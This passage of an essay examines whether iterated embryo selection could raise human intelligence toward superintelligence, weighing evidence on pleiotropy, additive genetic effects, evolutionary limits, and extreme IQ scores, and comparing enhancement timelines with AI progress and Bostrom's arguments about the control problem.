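*Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016), a Slate Star Codex post by Scott Alexander, collects evidence that clever people are healthier than others, the opposite of what the car analogy would predict for ordinary differences in intelligence. People with high IQs tend to be taller and fitter, and they have less heart disease and diabetes. Someone with an IQ of 115 is about 20 per cent more likely to live to 76 than someone with an IQ of 100. Alexander cites a study that attributed 95 per cent of the link between intelligence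 and lifespan to genes. He warns that he is not a geneticist and asks readers to treat the whole argument as speculation.

Researchers can now check this with DNA. A genetic correlation measures how far the variants that raise one trait also raise another, on a scale from −1 to 1. *What genome-wide association studies reveal* reports many significant genetic correlations between intelligence and physical health.

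But some of the benefit probably comes through schooling. *Genetically predicted education attainment in relation to somatic and mental health* found that variants for intelligence were associated with eleven conditions, including heart disease, lung cancer and type 2 diabetes. After the researchers adjusted for variants that predict education, only the association with schizophrenia remained. Variants for education were also associated with less smoking and lower body weight, while those for intelligence were not. If intelligent people are healthier partly because they stay in school longer and smoke less, adding ten more SDs of intelligence would not make them ten times as healthy.

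For psychiatric conditions the picture is mixed. *Shared genetic aetiology between cognitive functions and physical and mental health* gives these genetic correlations from UK Biobank:

| Condition | Verbal and numerical reasoning | Education |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | −0.30 | 0.13 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.11 | 0.22 |
| Autism | 0.19 | 0.34 |

Alzheimer's disease correlated negatively with reasoning and education. More recently, *Splitting schizophrenia* reported correlations with IQ of −0.22 for schizophrenia and −0.07 for bipolar disorder. Selecting for intelligence alone should therefore slightly reduce the risk of both disorders.

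Selecting for education might not lower the risk of schizophrenia. *A combined analysis of genetically correlated traits identifies 187 loci* found that variants acting only on intelligence tend to protect against schizophrenia, while those acting on both intelligence and education tend to raise the risk. This matters because researchers use data on education to improve their genetic scores for intelligence.

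Autism is the clearest case of a conflict. *Autism As a Disorder of High Intelligence* reviews four studies in different populations, all of which found that variants for autism go with higher intelligence. Suppose that 2 per cent of people are autistic, that additive variants account for half the variation in the underlying liability, and that the genetic correlation between autism and intelligence is 0.19. Raising the genetic part of intelligence by 2 SDs would then raise the share of autistic people to about 4 per cent, and a 10 SD increase would raise it to about 24 per cent. Many autistic people would object to counting this as harm, but the same calculation applies to any side effect that parents want to avoid.

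A breeder could select for intelligence while holding the liability to autism constant. With a correlation of 0.19 between the two, this would reduce the gain in intelligence by only 2 per cent. Holding ten unrelated traits constant, each with a correlation of that size, would reduce the gain by 20 per cent. Twenty such traits would reduce it by almost half, and a few more would eliminate it. Pleiotropy can therefore block selection, as Myers and Denton say, but only if many traits conflict with intelligence or some conflict very strongly. The correlations that researchers have measured so far suggest a moderate reduction.

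### Why effects look additive today

Myers's argument concerns side effects. A more damaging possibility for Hsu is that the variants would stop raising intelligence itself.

The evidence for additivity in existing populations is good. Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, examined 86 traits in Australian twins. The average correlation was 0.58 between identical twins and 0.29 between fraternal twins. Identical twins share twice as much of the relevant genetic variation, so additive effects would produce exactly this two-to-one ratio. They concluded that, across many species and traits, additive variance usually makes up more than half of the genetic variance and often nearly all of it.

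This is puzzling at first, because genes plainly do interact inside cells. Hill and colleagues explain it by how common the variants are. In one of their examples, an organism scores high if it has version B at one site and version C at another, or if it has neither. It scores low if it has only one of them. The effect of B depends entirely on C, and yet the variance can be almost wholly additive:

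| Frequency of both B and C | Additive share of genetic variance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 40% | 14% |
| 50% | none |

When C is rare, nearly everyone lacks it, so B almost always lowers the score and looks like a simple harmful variant. If C became common, B would almost always raise the score. The measured effects of B in the two populations would have opposite signs, and both would be correct. Most variants are either rare or nearly universal, so researchers who study one population at one time seldom notice such reversals. Hill and colleagues warn that the effects of variants may differ widely between populations with different variant frequencies. Ten generations of strong selection would produce a population with different frequencies.

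Hsu defends additivity with much the same reasoning, which he sums up as "linear combinations of nonlinear gadgets". His model with rare minus versions supports additivity further, because the ideal genome has the common version at every site, and any two common versions already occur together 81 per cent of the time. Selection would hardly ever create a pair that many people don't already carry. But nobody has tested thousands of them together, and an interaction that needs many variants at once would not show up in pairs.

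Some geneticists think the standard view is accepted too readily. *Open problems in human trait genetics* criticises researchers for commonly assuming the additive model without justifying it. Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability*, argue that selection uses up additive variance, so most of the variance that persists over evolutionary time comes from interactions. In a recent yeast experiment, *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, all genetic effects together explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in ten traits, while additive effects alone explained 38 to 76 per cent. The yeast came from a cross between several strains, which makes intermediate frequencies of gene variants more common and so exposes more of the interactions.

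Interactions need not stop a breeder, however. *Estimating directional epistasis* explains that selection speeds up if favourable variants tend to reinforce one another and slows down if they tend to cancel. The simulations in *Family-based selection* concern how variable a trait is. Interactions slowed the response in them, but the populations reached a similar level within 100 generations. In *Using deep learning models as a genetic architecture*, the model with the most complicated interactions responded slowly at first. Selection then turned some of the interaction variance into additive variance, and by generation 40 that model had overtaken the early leader.

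Debunking Denialism also cites missing heritability, because selection works mainly on additive variation and twin-study estimates may include other kinds. This is a good reason to use narrow-sense heritability, as Shulman and Bostrom did. A lower heritability estimate would reduce the expected gain from each round of selection, but it wouldn't create a ceiling just above the present human range.

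### Overshooting the best setting

*How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 essay by a co-founder of a gene-editing company, set off a long online argument about how far genetic gains can be extrapolated. The essay estimates that 500 edits could raise a child's IQ by about 50 points, and notes that breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. One critic replied that many variants probably act by raising or lowering the same few properties of the brain. If most people are slightly below the best level of one of these properties, every variant that raises it will look helpful, but someone who had all of them might go far past the optimum.

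A simple formula shows how misleading today's data could be in that case. Let *x* be a person's setting, in SDs from the average, and let

performance = 6*x* − *x*²

Performance peaks at *x* = 3, returns to its starting level at *x* = 6, and is far worse than average at *x* = 10. Yet if people's settings follow a bell curve, a straight line accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in performance. Geneticists studying this population would correctly report that the effects were almost entirely additive. They would then predict that a person at *x* = 10 would perform nearly 10 SDs above average. That person would actually perform about 6 SDs below average.

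In this example the best possible person is only 1.6 SDs above average, no matter how many variants influence the setting. If intelligence depends on many separate settings, this maximum rises with the square root of their number, to 5 SDs with 10 settings and 16 SDs with 100. Hsu's formula therefore needs the number of things in the brain that can vary independently, which is unknown and may be much smaller than the number of variants.

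Defenders of the essay replied by citing Shawn Bradley, a retired basketball player who is 2.29 metres tall and has no known hormonal disorder. His genetic score for height is about 4.6 SDs above average, so in his case the variants kept adding up well outside the usual range. But he is only one person, and researchers chose him because he was extremely tall and healthy. Height is also easier to extrapolate than intelligence, because longer bones always add height. The critic who warned of overshooting had compared intelligence to basketball skill, which improves as players approach two metres in height but would collapse if they grew to 2.6 metres and could barely run.

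The debate also showed how much the forecasts depend on the model. After correcting mistakes and making other changes, the essay's author raised the estimate for 500 edits from about 50 points to about 85. A critic noted that this would take an average embryo to an IQ of 185, a level that only about 60 people alive would reach if scores followed a perfect bell curve. About 95 per cent of the people whose data went into the model have IQs between 70 and 130, so two models can fit that data equally well and still give very different predictions for someone at 185.

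The two sides ended up closer than they had first seemed. The enthusiasts said they didn't expect additivity to hold as far as 20 SDs and were aiming for about 7. They also accepted that researchers could probably validate IQ tests only up to somewhere between 150 and 170. The original essay had already advised against going much beyond natural human variation in the first generation.

Animals selected for behaviour have sometimes reached a limit fairly soon. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* mentions two experiments on mice, one selecting for wheel running and one for nest building, in which progress stopped after 20 to 25 generations. Natural selection may have counteracted the breeders' selection, for example because the extreme animals had fewer young, so the lines had not necessarily run out of genetic variation. These limits are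 more relevant to intelligence than a limit on oil in maize would be, because behaviour also depends on a brain. But 25 generations of selection is more than anyone has proposed for humans.

### Why evolution hasn't already done it

Myers asks why intelligence has improved so little in the past 100,000 years if it is such a great advantage. He thinks a child from the Ice Age, raised in a modern American home, would get a degree and a job at a bank. Evolution has had far longer than any laboratory to produce better combinations of genes, and it has not produced superhuman brains.

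The usual reply is that people still differ in intelligence, and much of the difference comes from common variants. If evolution had already maximised intelligence, everyone would have the best version of each. But a hidden drawback can also keep a variant that raises intelligence from spreading to everyone. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander gives the example of a variant worth about 0.3 IQ points. About 20 per cent of Europeans and a similar share of Japanese have two copies of the same version. Alexander infers that neither version can have had a large overall advantage since the two populations separated.

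Natural selection would act very slowly on a small advantage, though. If each extra SD of intelligence gave people 5 per cent more surviving children, a variant worth 0.3 points would have an advantage of only 0.1 per cent per generation. It would need about 4,400 generations, or 110,000 years, to spread from 10 per cent of copies of the gene to 90 per cent, so a purely beneficial variant could still be far from universal.

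Slight changes in thousands of variants at once would add up to a large change in the population's average. With a heritability of 0.5, the same 5 per cent advantage would raise average IQ by about 0.4 points per generation, or 37 points in 2,500 years. If it had continued for 100,000 years, the breeder's equation would give a gain of 1,500 points. Nobody can test the IQs of Ice Age people, but a change that large cannot have happened. For most of human history, then, the advantage of being cleverer than average must have been tiny, or something else must have cancelled it. This is the best form of Myers's argument, and the persistence of genetic variation doesn't refute it.

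It leaves open what the drawbacks were and whether they still matter. Slate Star Codex suggests that variants for intelligence may have weakened resistance to infection or required more food. Neither would be as serious now. Some variants might be helpful in one copy and harmful in two, like the sickle-cell variant, which protects against malaria in one copy and causes anaemia in two. Selection would then do more harm as the variant spread, because more children would inherit two copies.

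Much of the variation may instead consist of slightly harmful mutations that natural selection has not yet removed. Removing them should improve both health and intelligence, which would be the best case for Hsu. In his data, rarer versions did tend to lower ability. But a participant in the 2025 debate plotted results from a much larger study of education and found that rarer versions were about as likely to raise the trait as to lower it. Harmful mutations probably explain part of the variation but are unlikely to explain most of the effects of common variants.

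In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues at Harvard analysed DNA from more than 8,000 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years. They reported that variants associated today with higher intelligence scores and more schooling had become more common. If they are right, evolution had not exhausted the available gains when farming began, and may still not have.

Some enthusiasts have read far too much into this. One participant in the 2025 debate took it to mean that average IQ had risen from about 70 to about 100 in 9,000 years, but the underlying graph showed a rise of about 2 SDs in a genetic score, not in IQ. If the score explains 5 per cent of the variation in IQ, a 2 SD rise predicts a gain of less than 7 IQ points. Even that assumes that the variants had the same effects in early farmers as in people who go to school.

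Geneticists also thought for several years that they had strong evidence of recent selection for height in Europe, until two teams showed in 2019 that much of it came from subtle differences in ancestry that the original studies had failed to remove. Akbari and colleagues used newer methods, but they say it is unclear which traits were useful in the past. People might have benefited from patience, or from resistance to some disease, and the variants for those traits might happen to raise test scores now.

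### Energy, birth and wiring

An adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. If a brain twice the size used twice as much, an adult might need an extra 400 kilocalories a day, about as much as a large sandwich. Needing that much more food could have been fatal during a Stone Age famine, but the need would be easy to meet in a rich country today. It would be harder on young children, whose brains already use more than 40 per cent of their body's energy at the peak.

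Birth is a similar case, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Before modern medicine, a larger head could kill both of them, but Slate Star Codex points out that surgeons can now deliver such babies by caesarean section. A society that selected for larger heads over many generations would come to depend on surgery for nearly every birth, which is a drawback but not a biological limit on intelligence.

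Wiring is a harder problem. Doubling the volume of a brain makes its connections about 26 per cent longer. Signals travel faster in thicker fibres, so making the fibres about 26 per cent thicker would keep travel times the same, but each fibre would then take up twice as much room. If the larger brain also had twice as many fibres, its wiring would need four times the space in only twice the volume. A much larger brain would therefore have slower signals or fewer long-distance connections.

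All three limits apply mainly to brain size, which is only modestly correlated with intelligence. A large 2015 review by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. People with IQs of 100 and 150 have brains of broadly similar size that use similar amounts of energy. Selection could therefore raise intelligence to some extent by favouring whatever else causes the difference, before it reached these limits. Physics must impose a ceiling eventually, but nobody has worked out where it would be on any scale of intelligence.

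### How far the evidence reaches

The objection that genetic effects do not add up fails for gains of 10 to 30 IQ points, which are well within existing human variation. At a heritability of 0.5, such gains require a genetic change of about one to three standard deviations, and many millions of people already have genomes that far above average. Researchers have measured the effects of variants on people in this range, and the known side effects are small or favourable.

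The edge of the human range is closer than the scores of exceptional people suggest, because people with very high scores have usually had good luck as well as favorable genes. If heritability is 0.5, a person with an IQ of 150 gets on average 25 of the 50 points above the mean from additive genes. A child designed to have the same IQ, but with average luck, would need all 50 points from genes, and so would exceed the average number of relevant variants by about twice as much. Slate Star Codex misses this difference when it argues that the designed child should have no more genetic trade-offs than one born with an IQ of 150 naturally, though it does ask whether the argument has overlooked something.

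On the same assumption, the most favourable genome among the 100 billion people who have ever lived would add about 71 points, giving an IQ of 171 with average luck. Bostrom's ceiling of 65 points for five rounds of embryo selection is slightly below that. Gains of this size are plausible, since a few people have probably had such genomes and lived normal lives. But there are hardly any data on such people, and overshooting or interactions could easily make the real gain smaller than predicted.

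Bostrom's upper limit of 130 points for ten rounds of selection is about 12 genetic SDs above average, probably nearly twice as far as any human has been. Slate Star Codex is generally optimistic but describes how harms could compound at IQs of 200 or 300. If ten genes protect the heart and each can be traded for intelligence, losing one may be harmless, but losing all ten could be fatal. Nothing in human genetics shows that the gains would continue this far. Hsu's formula shows that there is enough variation to describe such a genome, but it can't predict what the person would be like.

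Maize and chickens did change this much, but their breeders could check the results in every generation. Breeders of humans would have to wait for each generation to grow up before they could check, and would lose the speed that makes selecting embryos attractive.

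## Would the result be superintelligence, and would it come in time to matter?

Bostrom's table of gains also has a row for a person with the best version of every additive variant. It puts the limit at less than 300 points, or an IQ below 400. Hsu's figure was over 1,000. Even if the gains kept adding up that far, it isn't obvious what such a score would mean, or that anyone who had it would be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

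### What could an IQ of 1,000 mean?

An IQ score describes a person's rank against a sample of test-takers whom the publisher chose to resemble the population. Someone who beats 84 per cent of the sample gets 115. The fourth edition of the Wechsler adult scale, a widely used test, had a sample of 2,200 people. About three of them should have scored above 145, and there was only about a 7 per cent chance that anyone in the sample was above 160, where the scale stops.

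An IQ of 250 is 10 SDs above average. On a perfect bell curve, about one person in 130 billion trillion would score that high, so finding one would take more than a trillion times as many people as have ever lived. The highest scorer among the eight billion people alive today would be expected to reach about 195. No publisher can assemble a sample that would calibrate a test at 250.

People report scores above 200. A commenter on *SRG 4* repeats such a claim by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Many of these scores come from an older method for children, which divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100. A five-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old scored 200. That score isn't a rank, and the method makes no sense for adults, because their performance doesn't keep rising with age.

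An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 SDs above average. It could mean that the estimated effects of a person's gene variants add up to 900 points above average. That total describes the person's DNA, and it predicts ability only if the effects stay the same size across that whole range. The score would not be useful as a rank, because it would mean one person in a number with 784 digits. It also wouldn't mean "ten times as intelligent as average", because the IQ scale has no true zero. For the same reason, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

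Bostrom makes much the same point about machines. He imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455 and asks, "then what?" He argues that IQ scores are informative because researchers know how they relate to things that matter. Someone who scores 130, for example, has better prospects at school and in demanding jobs than someone who scores 90. No such data exist for people with an IQ of 250, so the highest figures in his own table are a better measure of how much selection has taken place than of what anyone could do.

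### Three meanings of intelligence

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a forum post from 2018, objects that Bostrom never settles on one meaning of "intelligence". Its author finds three in the book:

1. the ability to perform most or all of the mental tasks that humans can perform;
2. a single measurable quantity, rather like IQ;
3. skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end.

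The post is about AI, and discusses Bostrom's argument that a machine more intelligent than humans would be better at designing AI and could therefore improve itself faster and faster. According to the post, the claim about designing AI depends on the first meaning of intelligence, a bundle of separate human skills that includes designing AI, while the claim about accelerating growth depends on the second, a single quantity that can grow. But a bundle of skills has no single growth rate, and a machine with a great deal of the single quantity might still be useless at building AI.

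*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes a related objection from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks through having many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it".

The same confusion can arise with breeding, though neither of them is discussing it. A breeder would select on an IQ score, which is the second meaning, whereas Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance in virtually all domains, which is closer to the first. Someone bred for a high IQ could be far beyond every other human at some things and only excellent at others. Suppose that selection raised a child's IQ by 130 points (8.7 SDs), the ceiling for ten rounds of embryo selection. If some other skill correlates with IQ at 0.5, and the genetic gains carry over at the same rate, the child would be 4.3 SDs above average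 at that skill, and about 60,000 people alive today would be at least as good. At a skill that correlates at 0.8, the child would be 6.9 SDs above average, which is probably better than anyone alive.

Hanson's point weakens the case for selective breeding less than the case for a machine that rewrites itself. A breeder doesn't need to find a single thing to improve, because selection on a broad score changes thousands of genetic variants at once, and a breeder can add a neglected skill to the score. A commenter on the forum post argues similarly that an AI could improve itself on several variables at once.

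A more practical reply is that the definition hardly matters if the people are unusually good at science. Thousands of people as capable as von Neumann would be important even if no one could measure their intelligence. Bostrom himself sets the scale aside when he considers what a superintelligence could do, and asks instead whether a system would excel at each of six tasks, including technological research, strategic planning and persuasion.

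### Achievement within the top 1 per cent

This reply assumes that more ability keeps producing more achievement at the top of the range. *SRG 4* cites Kimberley Robertson and colleagues, who found that differences in ability predict later careers even among students in the top 1 per cent for quantitative ability. Their evidence comes from an American project that has given thousands of twelve- and thirteen-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for students about four years older. Ordinary school tests are too easy to show the differences among such children, but the SAT is hard enough.

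In 2005, Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,975 of these children after following them for about twenty years. Those in the top quarter of the top 1 per cent were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a high income or a permanent post at a leading university. A 2013 study followed 320 people who had scored at about the one-in-10,000 level. Of these, 44 per cent had doctorates by the age of 38, compared with about a quarter of earlier participants from the top 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of Americans.

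This is good evidence against the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering above an IQ of 120 or so. But one in 10,000 corresponds to an IQ of only about 156, and beyond that there are too few people to study. Doctorates and university posts also depend partly on being good at exams. Nor is high ability enough by itself. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman picked out about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys he tested and rejected, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did.

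By contrast, a 2023 study of 59,000 Swedish men found that ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. However, the scores came from a military test with only nine grades, and the top grade covers about 4 per cent of the population, so the study couldn't show whether the most able men in that grade earned more than the rest. Pay is also a poor measure of scientific achievement.

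### Would such a person be a superintelligence?

Bostrom's definition doesn't specify which humans a superintelligence has to outperform. The relevant comparison is presumably with the best humans in each domain, since most physics professors are already far better at physics than the average person. Someone 3 SDs above von Neumann might master any one field better than its specialists but, as another commenter on *SRG 4* points out, would not have the time or the memory to become an expert in every field.

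Bostrom expects less than this from individuals. He writes that the average person produced by iterated embryo selection might equal or somewhat exceed the most intelligent human in history, which implies that only outliers would go well beyond that level. Brundage reports that Bostrom, drawing on the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, selection that made people of Einstein's intelligence common would still leave them far short of superintelligence.

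Bostrom nevertheless concludes that biotechnology could achieve "at least weak forms of superintelligence". The third chapter of his book, which *Superintelligence 5*, from the same online reading group as *SRG 4*, summarises, describes three forms:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system, including today's companies and scientific communities.
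- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. Bostrom illustrates this with the difference between humans and chimpanzees, elephants or dolphins.

Selection has little prospect of producing the first, because everyone's neurons work at about the same speed.

The third seems unlikely too, at least from variants that people already carry. Bostrom attributes much of the human advantage over other animals to specialised brain circuits, such as those for complex language, and suggests that a new set of equally important circuits would make us superintelligent. But nearly everyone already has the circuits for language. Selecting among existing variants might improve those circuits without creating a new kind, just as selecting darker tulips never produced a blue one. However, Bostrom notes that fairly small changes in brain size and wiring separate humans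 from other apes, so large enough changes of this sort might produce a new kind of intelligence.

The collective form is the one he connects with embryo selection. He writes that a world with a large population of selected people might qualify if it also had the right culture, education and communications. A modest improvement would not be enough. He says that even a 50 per cent increase in the world's population would fall far short, but that a planet with a million times as many people as Earth would qualify.

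Raising the average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. About one person in 32,000 has an IQ above 160, or 250,000 people worldwide. If the average rose by 30 points and the spread stayed the same, one in 44 would be above that level, or about 180 million people. Bostrom's forecasts depend heavily on both the size of the gain and how many parents take part. If one birth in 400 involved choosing the best of ten embryos, he expects the effect over one generation to be "socially negligible". If the same share involved iterated selection with gains of more than 100 points, he expects the children to dominate elite science, medicine and law. At one birth in ten, his table lists the result as "Posthumanity".

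Readers of the book disputed whether more geniuses would mean more discoveries. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and argued that progress is limited by how much work scientists can notice and absorb. Others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said that each publishable experiment had to be much harder than the last. This commenter also doubted that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s and keep its present pace.

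Both explanations could be partly right, but how much selection would help depends on which matters more. If attention is the limit, adding millions of brilliant researchers would achieve much less than you would expect from so many people, whereas if the remaining problems are harder, people with more ability might be exactly who is needed to solve them.

### Neurons and computer hardware

Bostrom thinks the most radical forms of superintelligence are more likely to be machines, mainly because of limits that selecting parents or embryos would not remove. The table gives his 2014 figures.

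| | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of the basic elements | 200 per second | 2 billion per second |
| Speed of internal signals | up to 120 metres per second | 300 million metres per second |
| Largest size at which a signal can cross and return in 10 milliseconds | 0.11 cubic metres | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet |

These figures don't mean that a computer thinks ten million times faster than a person, because a brain makes up for its slow parts by using a great many of them at once. Bostrom thought in 2014 that the brain still compared well with the best supercomputers. The human brain is also far below the size limit in the table. An adult's takes up about 0.0013 cubic metres, so one eighty times larger would still be within the limit, though birth, energy and wiring would cause problems long before a brain reached that size.

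Copying may be a bigger advantage than speed. A capable program can run on as many machines as its owner can afford, and every copy starts with everything the original has learned. A brilliant person's child is born knowing nothing of what its parents learned and needs about twenty years of care and teaching.

### When would selected children start work?

Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the mathematician Irving John Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". A commenter on *SRG 4* replaced "machine" with "person" in the passage and asked whether the argument still worked. In principle it does, since cleverer people could find better ways of making clever people. But each generation would have to grow up before it could improve the next, so each step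 would take twenty years or more.

If parents chose an embryo in December 2026 for an expected gain of a few IQ points, the child would be born in 2027, turn 18 in 2045 and finish a doctorate in the early 2050s. Iterated selection would take longer, and ordinary breeding would take centuries. If laboratories could make reliable human eggs and sperm by 2036, which is optimistic, and ran ten rounds of selection in four years, the first children would be born in about 2041 and start research careers in the 2060s.

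When Bostrom wrote, enhanced people might have arrived in time to matter. He allowed five to ten years for gathering genetic data, ten for the practice to spread and twenty to twenty-five for the children to grow up, so he expected no significant effect before the middle of the century. Forecasts for AI gave a similar date. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, also from 2014, he cites a survey in which leading researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050.

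AI has since moved much faster than human genetics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859, with the help of the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The same month OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its AI agents had completed 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. In its September report, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when a child from an embryo chosen today would be about six months old.

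### Should enhanced people come first?

In The Conversation, Bostrom argues that enhanced humans would bring forward the day when machines overtake us, because cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science. He never expected enhanced humans to keep up with machines, and he thinks biological enhancement could matter mainly through this faster progress. If building a superintelligent machine proved too hard for today's humans, their enhanced descendants might still manage it.

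He still thinks it would be better on balance to have the enhanced people first, because they could help with what he calls the control problem, making a superintelligent machine safe. If greater intelligence sped up all research equally, the machine would arrive sooner, with the same amount of safety work done. But he suspects that safety depends more on foresight and theoretical insight than on trial and error, so it should benefit more from exceptional ability than AI development does. Smarter societies might also see sooner that the problem needs solving. A commenter on *SRG 4* is less confident, since smarter people can also come up with more dangerous ideas.

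Others support enhancement because they want to delay AI. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has called for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and has suggested raising human intelligence in the meantime so that more capable people can work out how to proceed. On this view, the timetable above is a reason to slow AI down, which governments could in principle do, rather than to give up on enhancement.

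But even on the optimistic dates above, a halt that began now would have to last into the 2050s before children from today's embryos could contribute much, and into the 2060s for those from iterated selection. Every country able to build advanced AI would have to keep to it for that long. Another commenter on *SRG 4* wrote in 2014 that enhanced people might reduce the risks to humanity's survival if we last long enough for them to mature. The children might also prefer not to go into research, and some of those who did would probably want to build AI.
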